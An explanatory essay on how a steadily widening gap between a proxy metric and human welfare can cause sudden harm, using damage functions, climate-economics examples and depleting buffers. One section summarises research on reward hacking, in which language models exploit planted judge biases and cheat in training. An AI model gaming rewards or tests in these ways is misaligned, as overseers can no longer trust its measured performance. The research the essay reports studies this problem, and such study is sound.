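# How a Steadily Widening Gap Between a Metric and Human Welfare Can Cause Sudden Harm

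## What is the difference between a widening proxy gap and the harm it does?

A proxy is a measurable quantity that people pursue in place of something harder to measure. Schools track test scores as a proxy for education, and governments track GDP as a proxy for welfare. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* adds the example of step counts, which stand in for health. A proxy is often the only workable basis for a decision, since the real goal may be too complicated to measure. But a proxy usually leaves out part of the goal, and pursuing it can draw time, money or attention away from that part.

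In Neth's example, a university department adopts publication count as its measure of research success. At first, the research improves as the count rises. But staff have limited time and the count does not measure originality or significance, so they soon submit many variations of the same paper to journals, and the count keeps rising while the research gets worse.

This pattern is usually called Goodhart's law, commonly worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart made a narrower observation about monetary policy in 1975, that statistical regularities tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) credits Strathern with the general version, while *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) traces the modern formulation to Hoskin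 in 1996.

Goodhart's law doesn't specify how quickly people are harmed once a measure stops being reliable. A proxy can drift away from what people need in small, regular steps for years with almost no visible damage. Most of the damage can then arrive within a short period, even if the drift has not sped up.

### Measuring the gap and the harm separately

The proxy gap, G, is how far pursuing the proxy has displaced the unmeasured things people need. In the department, G could be the weekly hours that staff have moved from checking results and working on hard questions to producing extra papers. Harm, H, is the resulting loss of human welfare, for example when a hospital acts on a wrong finding that nobody had time to check. G and H have different units, and H need not grow in proportion to G.

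Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, give a model that shows what a suitable unit looks like. They describe the world by a list of attributes that people value, and they give an optimiser a proxy that covers only some of them, leaving the rest as "unmentioned attributes". A resource constraint ties all the attributes together, so that past some point more of one means less of another. In their example, the designers of a system that recommends online content care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but include only the first two in the proxy. The constraint represents users' finite attention and the limited space on the screen. The gap is then the attention and screen space that has moved away from diversity and well-being, and an observer could state it without knowing whether anyone had suffered.

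If someone defined the gap as lost welfare instead, G and H would be the same number. A steadily widening gap would then mean steadily growing harm by definition, and there would be nothing left to explain. Much of the machine-learning literature uses a definition close to this. Gao and colleagues, for instance, speak of the gap between a proxy's score and the score on the true objective. If the true score drops by a point while the proxy score stays the same, that gap widens by a point. This is a sensible way to express how badly a proxy misleads its user, but it already counts the harm as part of the gap.

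A subtler version of the same mistake is to stretch the scale of G wherever harm rises quickly, which can make almost any relationship look like a straight line. The analyst therefore has to measure G in units of the thing displaced, such as hours, hectares or dollars, and choose the unit before looking at the harm.

A simple example from Neth shows that the gap and the harm can be only loosely connected. True utility is the sum of two goods, happiness x and beauty y, and resources limit the feasible combinations to 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, with neither good below zero. The proxy counts only happiness, so maximizing it pushes beauty to zero. Utility falls from 6 to about 4.25 if people start with 3 units of each good, but rises from 4 to about 4.25 if they start with 2 of each. All the beauty is lost in both cases, but people end up worse off in the first and slightly better off in the second.

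### How steady growth in the gap can produce accelerating harm

A damage function, D, gives the harm for each present size of the gap: H = D(G). Researchers already use such functions for environmental damage. *Quantifying firm-level risks from nature deterioration* (2025), for example, feeds environmental pressures into a nonlinear function and obtains harm on a scale from 0 to 1. When the gap changes over time, the chain rule of calculus gives the speed at which harm grows:

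dH/dt = D′(G) × dG/dt

Here dG/dt is how fast the gap widens, and D′(G), the slope of the damage function, is the extra harm from one more unit of gap at its current size. If the slope is steeper at larger gaps, harm accelerates even if the gap widens at a constant rate.

Suppose the gap widens by one point every year. While the gap is small, the slope is 0.01, so people lose an additional 0.01 units of welfare each year, which would be hard to notice. By the time the gap is large, the slope has risen to 2, and they lose an additional 2 units each year. Harm is now growing 200 times faster, but the gap is still widening at the same rate, and a plot of the gap alone would show a straight line. In the department, staff might first lose the hours they spent polishing their prose, and later the hours they spent checking the data.

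Differentiating a second time separates the possible causes of acceleration:

d²H/dt² = D″(G) × (dG/dt)² + D′(G) × d²G/dt²

For a gap that widens steadily, d²G/dt² is zero, so the last term is zero too. The remaining term is D″, the curvature of the damage function, times the square of the rate at which the gap widens. Harm therefore accelerates only because the damage function curves, but doubling a steady rate quadruples the acceleration at any given gap size.

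Harm can increase steeply without a jump in the damage function, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes about AI risk. A threshold in the useful sense is a level of the gap around which harm changes far faster than it does elsewhere, and a smooth function can have one.

### Rise time as a measure of suddenness

To call harm "sudden", we need a numerical measure such as rise time, the time harm takes to go from 10% to 90% of its final level. If harm grows at a constant rate and then levels off, its rise time is 80% of the growth period, which gives a baseline for comparison.

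If the slope in the numerical case stays at 0.01 for 40 years, jumps to 2 for the next five, and then the gap stops widening, harm finishes at 10.4 units. It reaches 10% of that level about four months into the forty-first year and 90% after another 4.2 years. This rise time would be 36 years if harm grew in a straight line over the same 45 years.

An increasing slope alone does not make harm sudden. The slope has to be much more uneven than in Neth's example, or a different mechanism has to be involved. In that example, with 3 units of each good, happiness can grow for a while without reducing beauty, because some resources are idle. After that, each unit of beauty given up lowers utility by 0.33 units at the start and by 0.95 units, almost three times as much, by the end. But if beauty disappears at a constant pace, the rise time of the loss is still about three quarters of the period,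 barely below the baseline.

Rise time does not depend on the unit used for the gap, or on whether welfare runs from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 1,000. But calculating it requires the final level of harm, which, outside a model, observers learn only after the event.

### Why assume that the gap grows smoothly?

Sudden harm is harder to explain when the gap widens smoothly than when the gap itself jumps, so a smooth gap is a good starting point. But smoothness is an assumption, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell build into their model through continuous movement. Neth points out that we can't draw conclusions about speed without specifying the path that optimisation takes.

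The best-known measurements in support of the assumption come from Gao and colleagues, who worked with language models in 2022. Developers often train such models against a reward model, a second network that learns from human comparisons to predict which answer people will prefer. The reward model is a proxy for human judgement. Because human labels are expensive, the researchers let a large "gold" reward model play the part of the humans, trained smaller proxies on its choices, and then optimised against the proxies. They used reinforcement learning as well as best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. As their measure of distance they took d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised model and its starting point, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The gold score R then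 followed two simple formulas, with fitted constants α and β:

- Best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Both curves rise, peak and fall without a break. The team settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still fit when they tested it up to n = 60,000. The constants also varied smoothly with the size of the proxy reward model.

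The reinforcement-learning runs roughly match the situation in the chain rule. Without a penalty on drift, KL divergence grew roughly as the square of the number of training steps, so d grew at a roughly constant rate. Past the peak, the formula implies that the gold score lost per unit of d increases only with the logarithm of d, so steady movement did damage that built up gradually. The match is imperfect because d measures any change in the model's behaviour, including changes that matter to nobody. The gold score also came from a model, so the experiment could not capture mismatches between that model and what people want.

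Later work has mostly confirmed the hump-shaped curve, but the exact formula is less certain. Rafailov, Chittepu, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train no separate reward model, although a curve quadratic in d fit about as well. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), credits Gao and colleagues with showing that the gap between proxy and true reward grows in predictable functional forms. This slightly overstates their result, because their formulas describe the gold score and they could not find a satisfactory fit for the proxy score.

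Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, explain where the square root comes from. They treat optimisation as picking the best of many draws from a bell curve with spread σ, guided by M pairwise comparisons. For a KL budget of K, they show that the gain in true reward is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. Minimising this over t gives a ceiling of σ√(2K). A similar argument limits the gain that M comparisons can support, so the achievable gain scales roughly as √min(log M, K). With a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √log M explained about 95% to 99% of the variation in peak true reward. Plain log M did nearly as well, so the evidence is clearer for slow, smooth growth than for the square root. The theory covers the gain from optimisation but gives no formula for the decline afterwards.

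In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) observed declines in quality in models they trained to write stories. They rated quality on the Elo scale, which is used in chess to turn wins and losses into a single number. Between its peak and the end of training, the average run lost 60 points when the AI judge gave only a verdict and 130 when the judge reasoned first. One run fell from 803 to 501. These ratings also came from a learned judge, and the team chose not to derive a precise KL law from its records.

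Other results fit the assumption less well. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted a known bias in an AI judge, such as a preference for answers that praise themselves, and watched models discover it. The behaviour began anywhere from step 68 to step 478, and in nearly every affected run its incidence then rose by at least 40% within 100 steps, though the researchers describe its emergence as gradual rather than abrupt. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models given supervised fine-tuning almost never cheated at the start of reinforcement learning, but two of them reached peak cheating rates of 80–90% during training.

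Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, reported that for four of nine flawed proxies, true reward dropped sharply once the trained agent passed a critical size. This result concerns agent size rather than change over time, and greater capability does not always make the problem worse. *SpecBench* (2026) found that stronger coding models showed smaller gaps between their scores on visible and hidden tests, though the gap never reached zero.

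Theory also leaves the shape open. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) explains that an imperfect proxy can produce steady improvement, immediate decline, or a decline followed by recovery, depending on how its errors relate to the behaviour that optimisation favours. A proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount does no damage, because it still ranks the answers correctly. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) shows that the outcome also depends on how often extreme errors occur. As they become more common relative to extreme values of the true goal, further optimisation goes from useless to harmful. A smoothly widening gap is therefore a reasonable baseline, but it has exceptions, and the experiments behind it cover training runs, not institutions that pursue a metric for decades.

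### What harm can depend on

Given a smooth gap, there are three ways for harm to outrun it, and they differ in what harm depends on.

- **The present gap.** Here H = D(G) and the chain rule applies directly, so suddenness has to come from a steep stretch of the damage function.
- **The accumulated gap.** A buffer, such as savings or groundwater, can cover each year's shortfall until the total exhausts it. *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026), a deliberately minimal and uncalibrated model of finite buffers, produces thresholds from continuous dynamics, with no outside shock.
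- **A system that reacts to the gap.** A fish stock shrinks when the catch exceeds what it can replace, and the same catch then takes a larger share of the fish that remain. Once a load passes the carrying capacity of such a system, the damage can continue even if the load stops growing.

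## Which damage functions turn steady growth of the gap into sudden harm?

In the simplest case, harm depends only on the present gap. To compare damage functions of different shapes, suppose that the gap G grows by one point a year from 0 to 100, and that harm H rises from 0 to a final level of 1. The rise time in years is then the number of points the gap grows while H rises from 0.1 to 0.9.

### Four shapes on one example

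With a linear function, H = G/100, harm reaches 0.1 in year 10 and 0.9 in year 90. This 80-year rise time is the baseline.

A quadratic function, H = (G/100)², delays the harm. H reaches 0.1 when G is about 31.6 and 0.9 when G is about 94.9, so the rise time is about 63 years. Harm accelerates throughout, but even in the last year it grows by only about 2% of its final level, twice the average rate. People living through this would notice things getting steadily worse, but few would call the harm sudden.

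Higher powers shorten the rise time less than one might expect. For H = (G/100)^p, the rise time is 100 × (0.9^(1/p) − 0.1^(1/p)), or about 50 years for p = 3 and 20 years for p = 10. To get below nine years, p has to be about 24.

An S-shaped function does this much more easily. The logistic function is a common example:

H = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(G − 60)))

Harm reaches half its final level at a gap of 60, and k sets how steep the curve is there. H equals 0.1 when the exponential term equals 9, so G = 60 − (ln 9)/k, and by symmetry H equals 0.9 at G = 60 + (ln 9)/k. The rise time from 0.1 to 0.9 is therefore 2(ln 9)/k, or about 4.39/k years. That is 8.8 years for k = 0.5 and 2.2 years for k = 2.

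A step function with no harm below 60 and full harm from 60 onwards has a rise time of zero. The logistic curve approaches this shape as k grows.

| Damage function | Year harm reaches 10% | Year harm reaches 90% | Rise time (years) | Harm in year 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 10 | 90 | 80 | 40% |
| Quadratic | 31.6 | 94.9 | 63.2 | 16% |
| Logistic, k = 0.5 | 55.6 | 64.4 | 8.8 | under 0.005% |
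| Logistic, k = 2 | 58.9 | 61.1 | 2.2 | practically zero |
| Step at 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 |

The quadratic and logistic functions both curve upwards at first, so harm accelerates under both. The quadratic's curvature is constant over the whole range, but nearly all of the logistic's curvature is within a few points of 60.

How fast the gap grows doesn't change the ratio of rise time to baseline. If the gap grew by two points a year, every rise time above would halve, but so would the 80-year baseline. For k = 0.5, the rise time would still be 11% of the baseline.

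A short rise time also doesn't mean that the harm is large. Suppose the gap stops growing in year 55 on the logistic curve with k = 0.5. The harm then has a rise time of just 4.5 years, but it reaches only 7.6% of its level at a gap of 100. Anyone who reports a rise time should also report the size of the harm.

### Why harm might follow an S-shaped curve

Adding up many individual steps can produce an S-shaped curve. Suppose each person copes with the gap until it reaches a personal breaking point, then suffers the same fixed loss. Total harm at any gap is proportional to the share of people whose breaking point lies below it.

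If people's breaking points are spread evenly between 0 and 100, total harm rises in a straight line as the gap grows, even though each person is harmed abruptly. If the breaking points cluster around 60 in a bell shape with a standard deviation of about 3.6 points, total harm follows the logistic curve with k = 0.5. A standard deviation of 0.9 points gives the curve with k = 2.

Evidence that individuals fail suddenly doesn't show that a society will too, because total harm rises suddenly only if many people reach their limits at nearly the same gap. This is more likely when they share one water supply or one hospital, for example, than when they rely on separate ones.

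### Nordhaus and Weitzman on climate damage

Climate economists publish damage functions with numerical coefficients, so their field provides a real example. The gap corresponds to global warming, T, in degrees above the pre-industrial temperature. The harm is the share of output or consumption that people lose.

The best-known damage function belongs to DICE, a model of the climate and the economy that William Nordhaus has developed since about 1990. Barrage and Nordhaus (2023) describe the latest version in *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon*. They assume that damage depends only on the present temperature, and they acknowledge that this leaves out, or captures only indirectly, the effects of the duration and speed of warming. DICE is thus an example of harm that depends only on the present gap.

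Weitzman (2012), in *GHG Targets as Insurance Against Catastrophic Climate Damages*, asked how much economists might be misled by the usual quadratic form. He took the coefficient from Nordhaus's 2008 version of DICE and wrote the share of consumption that people keep as

C = 1 / (1 + (T/20.46)²)

He then added a third term to the denominator:

C = 1 / (1 + (T/20.46)² + (T/6.081)^6.754)

The exponent of 6.754 makes the new term tiny at low temperatures and dominant near 6 °C. DICE-2023 uses a simpler formula, in which the share of output lost is 0.003467 × T². The three formulas give the following losses.

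| Warming | Nordhaus (2008 coefficient) | DICE-2023 | Weitzman |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 °C | 1.5% | 2.2% | 1.7% |
| 4 °C | 3.7% | 5.5% | 8.9% |
| 6 °C | 7.9% | 12.5% | 50% |

At 2.5 °C, Weitzman's function and the older quadratic differ by about a quarter of a percentage point. At 6 °C, Weitzman's loss is more than six times as large. Between 2008 and 2023, revisions to the quadratic raised its loss at 2.5 °C by more than the difference between the two shapes at that temperature (see the DICE-2023 column). An economist who found losses of 2% at 2.5 °C could fit either shape to them.

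Weitzman based his curve on judgement rather than data. He chose two points, a 50% loss at 6 °C and a 99% loss at 12 °C, and solved for the two parameters that fit them. For the second point he relied on a heat stress study, which estimated that with 11–12 °C of warming, more than half of today's population would live in places where, at least once a year, about six hours of exposure would kill. The older quadratic gives a loss of only 26% at 12 °C and still leaves people with 56% of their consumption at 18 °C, which Weitzman found far too mild. But he was also candid about his own curve, writing that "all damage functions are made up", especially for extreme situations.

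Barrage and Nordhaus calibrated their damage function for warming of 1–4 °C and attach a "warning label" to its use at higher temperatures. Their estimate for 3 °C adds together a 1.62% loss from published studies, 1% for tipping points and 0.5% for other omitted effects. All three are combined in a single quadratic coefficient, so the allowance for tipping points raises the whole curve without adding a sharp bend.

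Suppose warming rises at a constant rate from 0 to 12 °C. On Weitzman's curve, the loss goes from 10% to 90% of its final level between about 4.1 and 8.3 °C, which takes 35% of the period. The same rise takes 66% of the period on the older quadratic curve and would take 80% on a straight line. Weitzman's curve is therefore much more sudden than the quadratic, but much less sudden than the logistic examples, where the rise takes 9% of the period or less. The rise could also be slow in calendar time, because Weitzman expects warming of 12 °C to take millennia.

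The shape of the damage function still matters a lot for policy. Weitzman considered greenhouse gas concentrations of 750 parts per million (ppm) of carbon dioxide equivalent and used a probability distribution for the resulting warming. The chance of losing at least half of consumption was about 19% with his own function and about 0.1% with the quadratic.

### Why losses at low warming cannot settle the shape

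Weitzman's extra term changes the loss by about a thousandth of a percent of consumption at 1.1 °C, roughly the level of 2019, and by less than a hundredth of a percent at 1.5 °C. No economic record is accurate enough to detect differences this small.

Emmerling, Waidelich and colleagues (2026), in *When Forecasts Meet Reality*, show how large the noise is. They used growth forecasts from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) to estimate what would have happened without new climate effects. This was reasonable because forecasts made a year or more ahead showed little relation to temperature, although actual growth was related to it. They then adjusted the forecasts with each of nine published damage functions and checked whether this brought them closer to actual GDP per person between 2011 and 2019.

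The unadjusted forecasts were wrong by 6.25% of GDP per person on average. DICE-2023 reduced this error by 0.06 percentage points, and the best of the nine functions, from a meta-analysis by Howard and Sterner, reduced it by 0.36 points. Correcting for the IMF's habitual optimism reduced it by 0.56 points, more than any damage function did. Some of the better functions' success may therefore come from predicting losses everywhere when forecasts were too high everywhere. Weitzman's function was not among the nine, and the test could hardly have distinguished it from a quadratic because the world warmed by only about 0.2 °C in those years. Emmerling and colleagues say that their method cannot validate the form of long-run damage.

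Much of the dispute in 2025 and 2026 has been about how large the losses would be at moderate warming. Economist Adrien Bilal told the Harvard Gazette (2024) that a further 2 °C of warming by the end of the century would cut output and consumption by 50%. In the IMF test, the damage function he developed with Diego Känzig raised the forecasts' average error by 0.25 points. It implied large falls in GDP per person in countries such as Canada and Japan, but their growth figures don't show them. The researchers who ran the test take this as a sign that the function overstates near-term effects, though its long-term projections may still be right.

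In an analysis described by the London School of Economics, warming of about 2.5 °C in 2050 lowers global welfare by 8–19%, and almost half of the damage comes from climate and economic tipping points. That welfare loss is several times what either Nordhaus or Weitzman calculated for 2.5 °C.

Higher estimates like these don't automatically make harm more sudden. If people lose half of their output after another 2 °C, much of the harm arrives early, and the remaining rise may be fairly even. Suddenness depends on how much worse the damage gets beyond the range that economists can observe, and the evidence on this is mostly expert judgement. *Recalibrating Climate Risk*, a report by the University of Exeter and the think tank Carbon Tracker (2026), drew on the views of more than 60 climate scientists. Its lead researcher reports that they unambiguously said current economic models systematically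 underestimate damage. The scientists may well be right that damage is underestimated, but their judgement doesn't establish the shape of the damage function.

Curtin and Burgess (2026), in *The empirically inscrutable climate-economy relationship*, argue that some problems with statistical studies of climate and the economy cannot be removed. The effect of temperature on an economy differs between regions and changes as countries get richer, but there is too little data to estimate all of this variation, so researchers have to assume some of it away. A few economic disasters and miracles can also dominate the result. When Curtin and Burgess replicated prominent studies, they found the estimates fragile. Some readers concluded that climate change barely affects growth, but Jabusch, writing in ProMarket, objects that the paper shows the limits of the data. Curtin and Burgess likewise say that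 their analysis does not dismiss the harm from carbon emissions.

*Nature* retracted a paper by Kotz and colleagues. According to the EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken*, the journal required a new submission because the global results were unexpectedly sensitive to data from one small economy, Uzbekistan, and those data contained an error. Kotz and his co-authors maintain that their main conclusions still hold after the revision.

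Meta-analysis does not solve the problem, because analysts still have to decide how to treat the few estimates for high temperatures. *Few and not so far between*, an older meta-analysis, found that duplicate estimates and omitted variables had made the fitted damage curve too flat. The size of that error depended greatly on the treatment of speculative estimates above 4 °C, which are the ones that would reveal any steep stretch in the curve.

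Many modellers now run several functions and compare the results. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) uses five. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) checks DICE-2023, which puts the loss at 3 °C at 3.12%, against an alternative that puts it at about 2.1%. The alternative was the most likely of seven functions fitted to 69 estimates, but it could still be wrong at temperatures for which there are hardly any estimates. *The Geoengineering Put* (2026) combines both ideas in one formula by adding a smooth term to a quadratic. The added term stays near zero well below a threshold temperature and then rises sharply. This is a convenient way to represent the disagreement, but the modeller still has to choose the threshold and the size of the added term.

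### Is the suddenness only a matter of scale?

A more basic objection to all of these comparisons is that the steady gap and the steep damage function might only reflect the scale chosen to measure the gap. If we take the logistic function with k = 0.5 and define a new gap, G*, as D(G), then harm equals G* and the damage function is a straight line. The same events are now described by a gap that stays near zero for 50 years and then jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 in 8.8 years.

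AI researchers had a similar argument about "emergent abilities", which several of them reported in 2022. These abilities seemed to be absent in small language models and to appear abruptly in larger ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the abruptness often came from the scoring. Suppose an answer consists of ten tokens (the short pieces of text that a model produces) and scores a point only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, its average score is p^10, the tenth-power curve from above. As p rises steadily from 0.8 to 0.9 to 1, the score rises from 11% to 35% to 100%. When the three researchers counted wrong tokens instead, much of the abruptness disappeared.

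Later replies limited this conclusion. Jason Wei, who had led the 2022 work, pointed out that all-or-nothing scoring is often the right choice, because an almost correct answer to an arithmetic problem is still wrong. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) compared models by their prediction error in training rather than their size. On some tasks, performance stayed at the level of guessing until that error fell below a threshold, even with smoother scores. So a change of scoring scale explained many of the jumps but not all.

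Wei's point also applies to harm, which should be measured by what people lose. If a patient recovers only when every step of a treatment is correct, plotting the share of correct steps gives a smooth curve but doesn't measure the patient's health.

The objection fails for the gap if the analyst fixes its unit in advance. A thermometer measures warming without data on crops or deaths, so the claim that damage rises steeply near 6 °C is substantive and could turn out to be false. But nobody can calculate G* without already knowing the harm.

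A relabelled scale also straightens the curve for only one kind of harm at a time. If crop losses rise steeply around 3 °C and heat deaths around 5 °C, a temperature scale that makes crop losses a straight line still leaves a bend in the curve for deaths. Stretching the scale again to straighten that curve would put a bend back in the line for crop losses.

This reply leaves more than one possible unit. Carbon dioxide causes the warming, and its concentration in ppm is as independent of harm as temperature is. *The Geoengineering Put* converts a concentration S into warming using T = 2.3 × log₂(S/280), so warming slows if the concentration rises by the same amount each year. Either quantity could reasonably count as the steadily growing gap.

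Harm can also be measured in different units. Weitzman's functions give lost consumption, but losing $1,000 hurts a poor person more than a rich one, so he converts consumption C into utility with the formula −1/(2C²). Under this formula, each further cut of the same size hurts more than the last.

The table below shows how much these choices matter. Each entry is the share of the gap's total growth during which harm rises from 10% to 90% of its final level. In every case, the gap ends at the equivalent of 12 °C. The conversion formula is probably unreliable at 12 °C, where it gives over 10,000 ppm, but it is good enough for comparing units.

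| Gap and harm measured in | Quadratic (2008 coefficient) | Weitzman |
|---|---|---|
| Degrees and lost consumption | 66% | 35% |
| Concentration and lost consumption | 73% | 24% |
| Degrees and lost utility | 62% | 15% |

The figures for Weitzman's function vary by more than a factor of two, so a single rise time means little without its units. But his function is far more sudden than the quadratic in every row. Because this difference holds across all the reasonable units, it is much harder to dismiss as a product of scale than one that appears only in a specially made unit.

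### Which claims survive a change in the utility scale?

Neth examines how much a claim about proxies depends on the scale of utility. His least demanding condition, Minimal Balance, requires that in every feasible state with the highest true utility, at least one attribute missing from the proxy is above its minimum. This depends only on which states are best, so rescaling utility doesn't affect it as long as the same states remain best.

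Actual Balance holds when some attribute omitted from the proxy is above its minimum today, and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's. It implies that maximizing the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than they started. The condition depends only on which states are better than others, not on how much better they are, so it still holds under any rescaling that preserves their order.

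Claims about the size of a loss need a stronger assumption about the utility scale. Neth defines "actual proxy loss" as the utility of the starting state minus the utility of the state that maximizes the proxy. To use this quantity, he assumes a scale that is fixed up to positive affine transformations, so we can multiply all utilities by a positive number and add a constant, but we can't stretch some parts of the scale more than others.

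Rise time is one of these more demanding claims, because affine transformations leave it unchanged but uneven stretching can alter it. Neth gives an example in which utility equals x, then replaces x with the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which keeps all states in the same order. If we apply this to the loss of welfare instead and set x = (G − 60)/2, harm grows in a straight line on the first scale, with a rise time of 80 years. On the second scale it follows the logistic curve with k = 0.5, with a rise time of 8.8 years. Someone who knows only how people rank the states can't tell which rise time applies.

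Someone can therefore accept that pursuing a proxy will end badly and still have no basis for saying that the end will be sudden. Judging suddenness requires comparing differences, such as whether people lose more between years 55 and 65 than between years 20 and 30. Deaths and years of healthy life can be counted, so their differences can be compared directly. For welfare as a whole, the standard method in decision theory is to ask which gambles people would accept. If they are indifferent between state B for certain and an even chance of A or C, then B lies halfway between A and C in utility. This fixes the utility scale up to affine transformations, which is enough for measuring rise time.

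Relabelling the gap as a level of harm works only if a gap of a given size always does the same amount of harm. It fails when a reserve absorbs the harm at first, because the same gap becomes ruinous once the reserve runs out.

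## How do buffers postpone harm and then let it arrive at once?

Until it runs out, a buffer such as a bank's capital or the groundwater under a farm can let people get everything they need even as the proxy gap widens. But each year's shortfall shrinks the buffer, so harm depends on the accumulated gap as well as the present one.

### How a buffer of 100 units runs out

Suppose a buffer holds up to 100 units and refills at up to 2 units a year. The gap draws 0.2t units from it in year t, so the draw grows by only 0.2 units a year. Harm is proportional to unmet need, which is the part of the draw that the refill and the stock together can't cover, so the example doesn't rely on a steep damage function.

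For the first ten years, the refill replaces everything the gap takes, and the buffer stays full. From then on, the stock shrinks at a rate of 0.2t − 2 units a year. By year t these losses add up to 0.1(t − 10)² units, which leaves a stock of

S = 100 − 0.1(t − 10)²

| Year | Draw (units a year) | Stock left | Unmet need (units a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 100 | 0 |
| 25 | 5 | 77.5 | 0 |
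| 30 | 6 | 60 | 0 |
| 40 | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| 41.6 | 8.3 | 0 | jumps from 0 to 6.3 |
| 50 | 10 | 0 | 8 |

The buffer runs out in year 41.6, when the accumulated losses reach 100. The draw is then 8.3 units a year and the refill covers only 2 of them, so unmet need jumps from 0 to 6.3 units a year, even though the gap keeps widening at the same steady rate.

If the gap stops widening in year 50, unmet need settles at 8 units a year, with a rise time of 4.4 years. Without a buffer, harm would have started in year 10 and had a rise time of 32 years.

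### What determines the size of the jump

Let B be the size of the full buffer, g the yearly growth of the draw, and τ the number of years since the draw overtook the refill. The stock is then losing gτ units a year, and it has lost gτ²/2 units in total. Setting this total equal to B gives τ = √(2B/g) as the time until the buffer is empty. Unmet need starts at gτ, so

Jump = √(2Bg)

In the example this is √(2 × 100 × 0.2) = √40, or 6.3 units a year. The refill rate doesn't appear in the formula because it affects only when the stock starts to shrink. The next table changes one number at a time.

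| Case | Stock starts to shrink | Buffer empty | Jump (units a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | year 10 | year 41.6 | 6.3 |
| Buffer of 200 units | year 10 | year 54.7 | 8.9 |
| Refill of 4 units a year | year 20 | year 51.6 | 6.3 |
| Draw grows by 0.4 units a year | year 5 | year 27.4 | 8.9 |

Doubling the buffer delays the failure by 13 years but makes the jump about 40% larger. The larger buffer also reduces total unmet need, which by year 60 adds up to 250 units with no buffer, 150 with a buffer of 100 and 50 with a buffer of 200. If the draw follows the same path in each case, people with the larger buffer have no more unmet need in any year than people with the smaller one.

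A larger buffer leads to more lasting harm if people wait for harm before they correct the trend, because the gap keeps widening while the buffer covers it. Suppose they react as soon as anyone goes short and need five years to stop the gap from widening. With no buffer, unmet need levels off at 1 unit a year. With a buffer of 100 units it levels off at 7.3 units a year, and with 200 units at 9.9.

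Harm can be sudden even if the gap stays constant. A steady draw of 5 units a year exceeds the refill by 3, so the original buffer runs out after 33 years, and from then on 3 of the 5 units go unmet each year.

### Why the same gap can do different amounts of harm

In year 25 of the original example, the draw is 5 units and nobody goes short. Suppose people let the buffer run dry and then, in year 45, cut the draw back to 5. The refill still supplies 2 units, but no stock is left to make up the difference, so 3 units a year remain unmet even though the gap is the same as in year 25.

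People can end the harm by cutting the draw to 2 units. Rebuilding the buffer requires a deeper cut and takes 50 years even with no draw.

The scale chosen for the gap can't explain the sudden harm. A draw of 5 causes no harm while the buffer can cover the shortfall, but 3 units of harm once the buffer is empty. Any relabelling of the present gap still gives that draw a single value, and no damage function can assign two amounts of harm to one value. Accumulated loss isn't enough to determine the harm either, because once the buffer is empty, a draw of 5 leaves 3 units unmet and a draw of 8 leaves 6. An observer needs to know both the draw and the remaining stock to work out the harm.

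A buffer also lets harm increase while the gap is shrinking, as long as the draw still exceeds the refill. This can't happen if harm depends only on the present gap and a larger gap always does more damage. *Changes in Valued "Capacities" of Soils and Sediments* (Stigliani, 1988) cites lakes in Ontario that continued to acidify although less acid was falling on them. Other kinds of delay could produce the same pattern, so it is evidence that harm depends on past gaps as well as the present one, and a buffer is one possible explanation.

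### Chemical time bombs

Soil is a buffer against acid rain. Burning coal releases sulphur dioxide, which forms sulphuric acid that falls with rain and snow. Many soils hold a store of base cations, positively charged ions such as calcium. When acid seeps through the ground, its hydrogen ions trade places with base cations, so the water that reaches the lake is less acidic. Some soils also retain the sulphate. Weathering of the bedrock slowly replaces the lost cations, like the refill in the model, but heavy acid rain uses them up faster.

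*Chemical Time Bombs* (Stigliani, 1991) defines a chemical time bomb as a chain of events in which slow environmental changes lead to the delayed and sudden release of harmful chemicals from soils or sediments. It calls the slow loss of storage capacity the "fuse" and the rapid release the "explosion". The International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry later added the term to its glossary, but its definition requires only that the harm come at an unknown future time, not that it be sudden.

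The report's main example is aluminium, which occurs naturally in soil and stays in place while the soil's pH is above about 4.2. (Each one-unit drop in pH means ten times the acidity.) Acid rain can fall for a long time with little effect on pH, because the soil's base cations neutralise it. Once they are depleted, pH drops quickly, and at around 4.2 the soil starts to release aluminium into the water, where it can harm trees and fish.

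Stigliani also gives a simple formula for the trigger. Let Y be the stress on a system and V its vulnerability. The effect is 0 while Y is less than 1/V, and 1 as soon as Y reaches 1/V. For example, a constant stress of 2 has no effect at a vulnerability of 0.4 but has its full effect at 0.5. Growing stress or growing vulnerability can therefore set off the release. The formula is all-or-nothing, so it doesn't give the size of the harm, whereas in the buffer model the size of the jump follows from the stock and the draw.

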